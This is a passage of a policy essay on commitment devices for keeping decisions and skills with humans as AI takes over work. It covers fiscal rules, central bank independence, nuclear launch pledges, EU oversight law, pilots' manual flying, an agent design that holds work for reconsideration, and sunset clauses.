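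New information is a good explanation for the defence exemption, because doubts about American support for Europe grew sharply in the days after the election. The infrastructure fund looks more like a preference reversal, since the bridges had been decaying for years. But Merz needed the votes of the Social Democrats and the Greens, who had wanted to relax the brake for some time, so he may simply have agreed to the fund to win their support.

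Across countries, fiscal rules seem to help somewhat. In *Do Fiscal Rules Constrain Fiscal Policy?* (2018), Friedrich Heinemann, Marc-Daniel Moessinger and Mustafa Yeter pooled 30 studies and found that rules are associated with tighter budgets. The effect was weaker in studies that tried to allow for reverse causation. As with central banks, thrifty countries may be more willing to adopt a strict rule and would have borrowed less even without it.

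### How tightly a rule should bind

A strict rule prevents bad spending but also spending that turns out to be necessary. An escape clause solves this if an outsider can verify the emergency, but often only the government itself knows how badly it needs the money. Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos modeled this case in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), where someone has present bias and also learns something about their needs that nobody else can check. They found that under fairly general conditions, the best rule is a simple ceiling on spending, with complete freedom below it.

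The best ceiling depends on how strong the temptation is and how much needs vary. Suppose the urgency of public spending averages 1 and is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 in a given year. A government with a β of 0.9 acts as though spending were about 11% more urgent than it is. The best ceiling is then the amount the government would choose when the true urgency is about 1.23. The ceiling restricts it only in more urgent years, which are 27% of all years and have an average true urgency of 1.36. When the true urgency is 1.23, the government acts as though it were 1.36, so the ceiling allows the amount that a planner without present bias would want for the average restricted year.

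With a β of 0.7, the best ceiling restricts the government in 69% of years. The ceiling should be tighter if the government has less to learn. If urgency varies only between 0.9 and 1.1, even a β of 0.9 justifies a ceiling that binds every year, because the overspending it prevents would do more harm than the freedom to respond would do good. A rule should therefore be tight where temptation is large compared with the useful information a decision-maker will gain by waiting.

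Inflation comes close to that case. Economists disagree about how to respond to particular shocks, but hardly anyone decides partway through the year that the country needs 10% inflation. Military spending is different, because a neighbour's invasion can change the right amount within a week. Information about AI also changes quickly, so a permanent ban on a type of handover needs much stronger justification than a delay or a compulsory review, which let people use what they learn.

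### Who binds whom

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster suggested that regular elections could be "the electorate's method of binding itself" against its own impulses, much as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he called this a mistake. Ulysses restricted only himself, whereas the people who write a constitution mostly restrict others, including political opponents and people not yet born. A person's far-sighted part can restrain an impulsive one, but no group in a society has a natural right to that role. Elster added that a constitution may not bind a society at all, because there is no one outside the society to enforce it.

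The German amendment illustrates both objections. The outgoing parliament passed it on 18 March 2025, after the election, because parties that might have blocked it would hold more than a third of the seats in the new parliament. Far-sighted planners in 2009 had limited what politicians could borrow in 2025, and a parliament that voters had already replaced then decided how much its successor could borrow.

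Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, replies that Elster's objections assume a real commitment must be self-imposed. She argues that circumstances people didn't choose can commit them, and that Elster's own work shows how a commitment can bind without making anything impossible. Someone who tells friends they have stopped smoking can still smoke, but their friends will make sarcastic comments. A constitution can work the same way. The German government could still borrow, but only after an open vote that required its rivals' support.

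Her reply answers the doubt about whether constitutions bind. It is less helpful to a voter who asks why a decision from 2009 should restrict them, since showing that a commitment exists doesn't show that it is fair. A better defence is that the alternative also binds people who had no say, because debt, inflation and lost skills restrict later voters and are often harder to reverse than a law.

### What a body for slowing AI handovers would need

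Central banks resist short-term pressure because voters and their representatives cannot easily direct them. This makes them an awkward model for preventing a gradual loss of human control, since Kulveit and colleagues count people's ability to steer institutions by voting among the safeguards that AI could erode. A powerful agency that ignored the public would also be politically vulnerable. Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan note in *Populism and central bank independence* that independence becomes fragile when politicians portray such institutions as obstacles to the will of the people.

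An agency of humans is still much easier to correct than a society that has forgotten how to work without AI systems. The agency's members serve fixed terms, have to explain their decisions, and depend on a law that parliament can change. Eijffinger and de Haan (2026) argue in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability* that openness is not enough and that governments should be able to penalise a central bank that misses its objectives. Similar penalties would be sensible for such an agency, but they require an objective that outsiders can check.

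Inflation is measured every month, but human control has no such index, so an agency with a duty to "keep humans in control" could declare success whatever happened. A narrower target might be the number of days an office would need to resume its work if its AI system were withdrawn. The agency could set a limit of ten days for a benefits office and test it once a year, without warning, on a sample of real claims. This target would be incomplete, because an office could pass the test and still follow the AI system's advice without question for the rest of the year.

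The agency would need its own experts to run such tests. The Federal Reserve employs hundreds of economists, so it doesn't have to ask commercial banks what interest rate would be best. An AI agency would compete for staff with companies that pay far more. If it made up for a lack of staff by letting an AI system assess handovers, it would itself be handing over some control to AI.

Legislators can also put pressure on an agency by threatening its budget. The Federal Reserve is protected from this because it pays its costs mainly from the interest on bonds it owns. A levy on AI developers could give an AI agency similar protection, but legislators could still cut its funding by changing the law. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, and in 2025 Congress cut the maximum it could draw by almost half.

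A narrow mandate would make the agency easier to judge and to accept. It could have the power to delay a handover that would be hard to undo, for a fixed period and with published reasons, while elected politicians kept the final decision on whether to allow it. The legal waiting period that Amodei has proposed for new AI models has roughly this form. Rogoff's result about central bankers suggests appointing people who value human control more than the average politician does, but who would still let a hospital adopt a system that saves many lives.

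The US Constitution is now an obstacle to such an agency. On the same day as the decision on Cook, the Supreme Court ruled in Trump v. Slaughter that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The reasoning probably covers any commission that issues binding rules, decides cases or sues companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The exception for the Federal Reserve rests on the historical tradition of independent monetary policy, as Jones Day's *For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies Are Unconstitutional* (2026) explains, so an AI agency could hardly claim it. Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority before the agency could act. These rules could backfire for an agency meant to delay handovers, because they would also make it harder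 to order a delay. Congress could avoid this by making delay the default and requiring a supermajority to shorten it.

Competition between countries would limit what even a well-designed agency could achieve. A country gains from lowering its inflation even if its neighbours don't lower theirs, which helps to explain why central bank independence spread without a treaty. But a country that slows its companies' use of AI may lose business to others. Courts, tax offices and benefits offices don't compete for customers, so an agency that began with them could slow some handovers without waiting for other countries.

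## Rules that keep a decision or a skill with humans

A few rules aim to keep a decision or a skill with humans, unlike central banks and budget rules, which limit what a government can decide without requiring a human to decide it. States have promised to keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons with people, European law gives people some protection from fully automated decisions, and aviation regulators have tried to keep pilots able to fly without an autopilot. A recent proposal would also have AI agents hold back finished work until the user has reconsidered the task.

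### Nuclear launch

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary included the same point. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the two countries had never made such a statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

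The statement is a political promise with no inspections or penalties, and either country could abandon it without telling the other. It also required little sacrifice. Sullivan said that neither country had seemed about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). So if both countries keep the promise, that is weak evidence that it restrains them. The Soviet Union kept humans in charge without such an agreement. In the 1980s it built Perimeter, a system for retaliating after an attack had killed the country's leaders, but left the final decision to officers in a bunker, as David Hoffman describes in *The Dead Hand* (2009).

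American commitments differ in what they reserve for humans:

| Text | What should stay human | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper (August 2022) | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons | Political promise |
| US–China statement (November 2024) | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political promise |
| US defence act for 2025, section 1638 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Statement of policy |
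| Senate committee's draft defence act for 2027 | Any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" | A prohibition, if enacted |

Under Section 1638, AI "should not compromise" the principle in the table, according to the text published by ETO AGORA. The principle covers how the president's orders are carried out, but the president might give an order because an AI system had reported incoming missiles and recommended a response. The 2022 paper also covers the information behind the decision. In May 2026 the Trump administration likewise promised to keep a human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

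The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft defence bill in June 2026. The bill would ban AI from launch decisions, but it omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to ban using AI to choose nuclear targets (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The House passed its own defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). On 23 July the Senate withdrew a motion to take up the committee's bill (BillTrack50, 2026). In mid-October that bill still had only the committee's approval (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). If the ban becomes law, it will bind the Pentagon, but Congress could remove it in any later defence act.

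The draft is much less strict about other weapons. It would allow AI to apply lethal force with "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the Pentagon already uses without clearly defining it. The committee largely followed a bill by two Democratic senators, who warn in their summary, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026), that the United States could lose a decisive military advantage if it fails to match Chinese and Russian investment in military AI. The draft's limits are therefore firm where handing control to AI offers little advantage, but vague where competitive pressure is strong.

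Present bias adds little to this explanation. In peacetime, automating the launch decision brings almost no immediate reward. Leaders would be tempted to automate it in a crisis if they feared that an enemy could destroy their chain of command within minutes, but even perfectly patient leaders would be.

A treaty would be hard to enforce because inspectors can't tell whether a president's advisers are relying on an AI system as easily as they can count missile silos. The nuclear powers have not agreed on what AI may do in nuclear operations, and the Arms Control Association reports no active talks on how to enforce human control. Russia says it keeps human judgement decisive, but it opposes using the term "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define it.

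### Human oversight in European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The usual example is a bank that lets software reject a loan application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly agreed to it. Where the exception is based on a contract or the person's agreement, they can still demand that a human intervene and contest the decision.

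Article 22 binds companies and public bodies. National data protection authorities enforce it and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, organisations could try to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. European regulators have said that token approval does not count as human involvement, and courts have taken a similar view. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to dismiss drivers was little more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself be a decision under Article 22 if lenders rely heavily on it.

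Legislators can still weaken the rule. Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU, but in 2025 it passed a law that allows most automated decisions not based on sensitive data, as long as people can obtain human intervention and challenge the result. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to let a company automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

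Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. Under the article, they should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a police list, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There is no evidence yet of how well these duties work in practice, because the EU has postponed them until at least December 2027.

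Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that requiring human oversight can work. The 41 policies he examined either restricted fully automated decisions, required that officials be able to override an algorithm, or required that officials' involvement be meaningful. He compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms, which shows that people often follow bad advice, override good advice, and misjudge an algorithm's accuracy. Explaining the algorithm's output to them doesn't reliably help.

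More importantly, Green claims that an ineffective safeguard can be worse than none. A government that wants to use a doubtful algorithm can reassure the public that an official makes the final decision. If the algorithm then harms someone, the official takes the blame, while the people who bought and built it escape responsibility. Green wants agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that people can actually supervise it, and to submit this evidence for public review before they use the algorithm.

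*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020), provides evidence against the pessimistic part of his argument. It studied child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had caused their software to show some wrong risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it sometimes required a supervisor's approval. But they also had information about each family from the call and from other records. Someone who sees only the software's output is much less likely to notice an error. So are people who have approved dozens of harmless requests, like the testers who let most dangerous commands through.

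Other replies accept much of Green's evidence but try to specify when oversight can work. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that overseers need the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit their role. Johann Laux (2023) proposes that institutions should distrust overseers as well as AI systems, for example by limiting overseers' terms and requiring them to give reasons. This is close to Green's position, since he also wants institutions to check whether oversight works.

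Present bias matters for the condition of self-control. Article 14 can require an employer to appoint a capable reviewer and provide a stop button, but it can't make the reviewer study every case. An authority could test reviewers by planting known errors, as a team could when checking reviews of its coding agent. If reviewers missed too many, the employer would have to change the work or stop using the system.

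### Practising manual flying

A pilot who leaves the autopilot on has an easier flight today, but may fly less well by hand if it later fails. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines that manual handling errors had increased, based on an analysis of flights, incidents and accidents. It encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand more often, in suitable airspace and when the workload was low. The EU's aviation regulator gave similar advice that year.

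This was only advice, so airlines could ignore it. In November 2013 the FAA also issued a binding rule, which required airlines to train pilots in simulators to fly slowly by hand, recover from a stall and cope with unreliable speed readings. Airlines had until March 2019 to comply. The FAA can enforce this rule with penalties and can repeal it only through a public rule-making procedure.

A crash in July 2013 showed why an airline's own policy on automation matters. The crew of an Asiana Airlines jet landing in San Francisco misunderstood what the automation was doing and let the speed fall too low. The jet hit a seawall, and three people died. American investigators found that Asiana had encouraged pilots to use automation as fully as possible. They recommended more manual flying in training and on normal flights.

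Research supports the worry about lost skill, though some skills seem to hold up better than others. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots and found that their instrument scanning and control of the aircraft were mostly intact, even when they reported little practice. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising a failed instrument.

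Pilots may therefore need to practise thinking ahead more than handling the controls. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep these mental skills if they stay actively engaged while the automation flies. Similarly, people who review an AI system's answers could predict the right answer before they see the system's, which would give them practice without removing the system.

Neither study randomly assigned pilots to extra practice, so the studies don't show how much skill such practice restores. It is also unclear how much practice the FAA's advice led to. In January 2016 the US transportation department's inspector general reported that the FAA could not tell how often airline pilots flew by hand. The FAA published fuller guidance in 2022, but it was also advisory.

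Present bias could explain why a tired pilot postpones hand-flying practice until the next flight, and a fixed simulator session would help because it doesn't depend on whether the pilot feels like practicing that day. But airlines also have good reasons to prefer the autopilot, which usually flies more smoothly and lets the crew pay more attention to other things. Hand-flying on a normal flight also exposes passengers to any mistakes. Simulators avoid this risk, although pilots in them expect something to go wrong.

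The Senate's draft defence act would order an assessment of how AI affects soldiers' ability to retain their skills, according to the table of contents in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026).

### Schrage's reflective escrow

Most rules about human control restrict what an AI system may do. Schrage's *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, a working paper from August 2026, instead proposes a commitment device inside the system. Schrage draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1978 described self-management as a contest between selves that share a body but want different things, as when one hides the cigarettes and another goes looking for them.

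Schrage adds an AI agent to this contest between selves. An agent that does whatever its user last asked helps the self that is typing, even if that is the wrong one. Schrage imagines a finance chief who clears 17 of an agent's recommendations after midnight, mostly by approving them, so an exhausted self overrules the one that set the company's priorities.

His remedy is "reflective escrow", in which the agent completes the task but holds the result until the user submits a revised instruction. The revision must change an assumption, the criterion for success, a constraint or a trade-off, not just the wording. Most actions would go through without a hold, and only consequential conflicts would require the user to reconsider.

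In a second example, the finance chief has told the agent to flag any renewal of a supplier's contract above a 5% threshold before accepting it. At 11 p.m., the same person tells it to push such a renewal through. The agent logs that the renewal exceeds the threshold and that the user has asked to override it, then points out the conflict to the user without complying or refusing. Schrage wants a written charter to set such rules in advance. In his sample charter, the finance chief can reverse earlier decisions, but the agent has to ask what has changed.

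That is the right question for detecting a preference reversal, because the answer shows whether the change came from new information or from present bias or tiredness. A log of such conflicts over several months could provide the missing comparison between plans and later choices for developers and company boards.

In Schrage's account, a self counts if it can bind the others, and he does not assume that any one self has a natural right to rule. He thinks the charter has authority because the user wrote it after reflection, away from temptation, and accepted that later results would be used to judge it. Strotz trusted people's comparisons between distant dates for a similar reason. But this still favours the self that plans, and someone who writes a charter in a moment of ambition may set rules that make every working day miserable.

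The user enforces the arrangement on themselves, with the agent's help, and can undo it by rewriting the charter or switching to a different agent. A tired user could more easily get around it by inventing a new assumption or asking another AI system to write one. Somebody has to judge whether the new assumption is genuine, and if the agent does, it takes over a decision that used to belong to the human.

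The required revision also takes effort, which can be wasteful. Suppose it adds an effort of 3 each time the insurance manager hands over another type of claim. With a β of 0.7, she counts a later loss of 10 as 7, so she now accepts only steps that save her more than 10. Those steps were worth taking before, but the added effort can make them harmful. A step that saves her 11 would have left her 1 better off without the revision, but leaves her 2 worse off with it, because the effort reduces her saving to 8 and she still loses 10 later.

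An overnight hold would avoid this, because she accepts bad steps only when the saving is immediate, but some work can't wait until morning. Escrow is also better than a simple hold if revising the instruction improves the work or the user's judgement, as Schrage expects.

He reports no trial and says he uses the vocabulary of game theory without its mathematics. He suggests several measures, including how often people accept an agent's recommendation unchanged. Someone who revises one of 17 recommendations accepts about 94% of them unchanged. As he acknowledges, this figure could describe either an expert who trusts a good agent or someone who has stopped paying attention. A trial could randomly assign users to escrow, an overnight hold or immediate release, and include some faulty work in all three groups. If escrow caught no more faults than the hold, the extra effort it requires would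 be hard to justify.

Schrage also warns that employers could use the records for surveillance. He would let employees write their own charters, and the company could check only that a charter exists, that the employee agreed to it, and that departures from it are visible. Competition could weaken this arrangement, since an employee who clears more recommendations per hour may look more productive than one whose agent keeps asking questions.

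### Expiry dates and permanent bans

A legislature can allow an AI system to make certain decisions until a fixed date, after which humans take over again unless the legislature renews the permission. This kind of sunset clause makes human control the default, so supporters of the handover have to win a new vote to extend it, and legislators can use what they have learned in the meantime. Under a permanent ban, new information has less influence on the decision.

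Experience with other laws suggests that renewal often becomes routine. After pub bombings in Birmingham in 1974, the British Parliament passed temporary counter-terrorism powers within days. It renewed or re-enacted them for a quarter of a century, then replaced them with a permanent law. Parliament also had to vote every six months on keeping the Coronavirus Act of 2020. The House of Commons renewed it by 330 votes to 24, then by 484 to 76, and finally without a counted vote, although ministers dropped some powers early.

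In a similar case, each year from fiscal year 2017, the US Congress passed a one-year ban on the Air Force deploying fewer than 400 intercontinental ballistic missiles. The 2026 defence authorization act made the minimum permanent, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, which calls the number arbitrary.

Renewals are especially easy to overlook when they come in a large bill. More than 40 sections of the Senate's draft defence act for 2027 are titled as extensions of some authority, deadline, programme or restriction. Four of them extend restrictions on moving detainees out of Guantánamo Bay or closing the prison there. Another section repeals an expiry date. Committees may have reviewed many of these provisions carefully, but a senator who opposed one extension would have little chance of stopping it by voting against the whole military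 budget. Congress has also extended laws just to gain time. MeriTalk reported that it used a temporary funding bill to extend a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats until 30 January 2026.

Routine renewal isn't always a mistake, since a useful power should continue. Some expiry dates have also led lawmakers to limit or end a power. The USA Patriot Act of 2001 gave 16 surveillance powers an expiry date at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and repeatedly extended the other two. But in 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using one of the temporary powers to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When that power expired in June 2015, Congress renewed it only with a ban on bulk collection, and in March 2020 Congress let it lapse. The expiry date gave opponents leverage, but they needed Snowden's disclosure to use it.

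Since 1977, a Texas commission with its own staff has reviewed most state agencies about every 12 years and published recommendations. Under the state's sunset law, an agency closes unless the legislature passes a law to continue it. Texas has abolished around 40 agencies outright and reorganised many more. About three dozen American states adopted sunset laws in the late 1970s and early 1980s, but many later suspended or repealed them, partly because the reviews took so much work.

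Present bias creates a further problem, because an expiry date can force the decision just when the effort of taking the work back is immediate. Suppose the AI system's authority over the insurance manager's claims expires today. Taking the work back would take an effort of 20 now and bring a benefit of 25 later. With a β of 0.7, she counts the later benefit as 17.5, so she renews the authority for a year. If someone had asked her a year earlier, she would have counted the effort as 14 and the benefit as 17.5, and would have let the authority lapse. A naive manager would renew it every year.

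Well before an AI system's permission expires, the institution using it should decide whether to renew it, and should need someone else's agreement to reverse that decision. A benefits office could decide in January 2028 whether an AI system should keep assessing claims after January 2029. If it decided against renewal, it would have a year to hire and train staff. But if it had already lost everyone who knew the work, a year might be too short, and the office would have to let the system continue. The permission should therefore require the office to keep enough trained people to take over.

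It also matters whether the permission or the safeguard expires. In July 2026 three members of the US House introduced a bill on autonomous weapons that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, but only for the first five years, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). AI may be much more reliable by then, which is a reasonable argument for revisiting the rule. But if Congress did nothing, the check would end even if AI were no more reliable. This happened with the ban on many semi-automatic assault weapons that Congress passed in 1994, which expired after ten years because Congress did not renew it. A safer bill would keep the check until Congress voted to remove it.

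Permanent bans make most sense where a mistake would be irreversible and new information is unlikely to change the answer. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons meets both conditions fairly well. Sahoo's rule of compulsory human deliberation is harder to apply permanently, because people will disagree about which decisions are important enough to require it and AI systems will improve. An expiry date matters less for a short delay, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, because each wait ends by itself.

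For most other handovers, a permission that expires is the better choice, if an independent body reviews each one separately and publishes its findings. This body could borrow the surprise test for benefits offices and have staff work for a day without the AI system. If the staff couldn't, legislators would learn that the power to take the decision back could not be used in practice, and they would learn it in time to train people.
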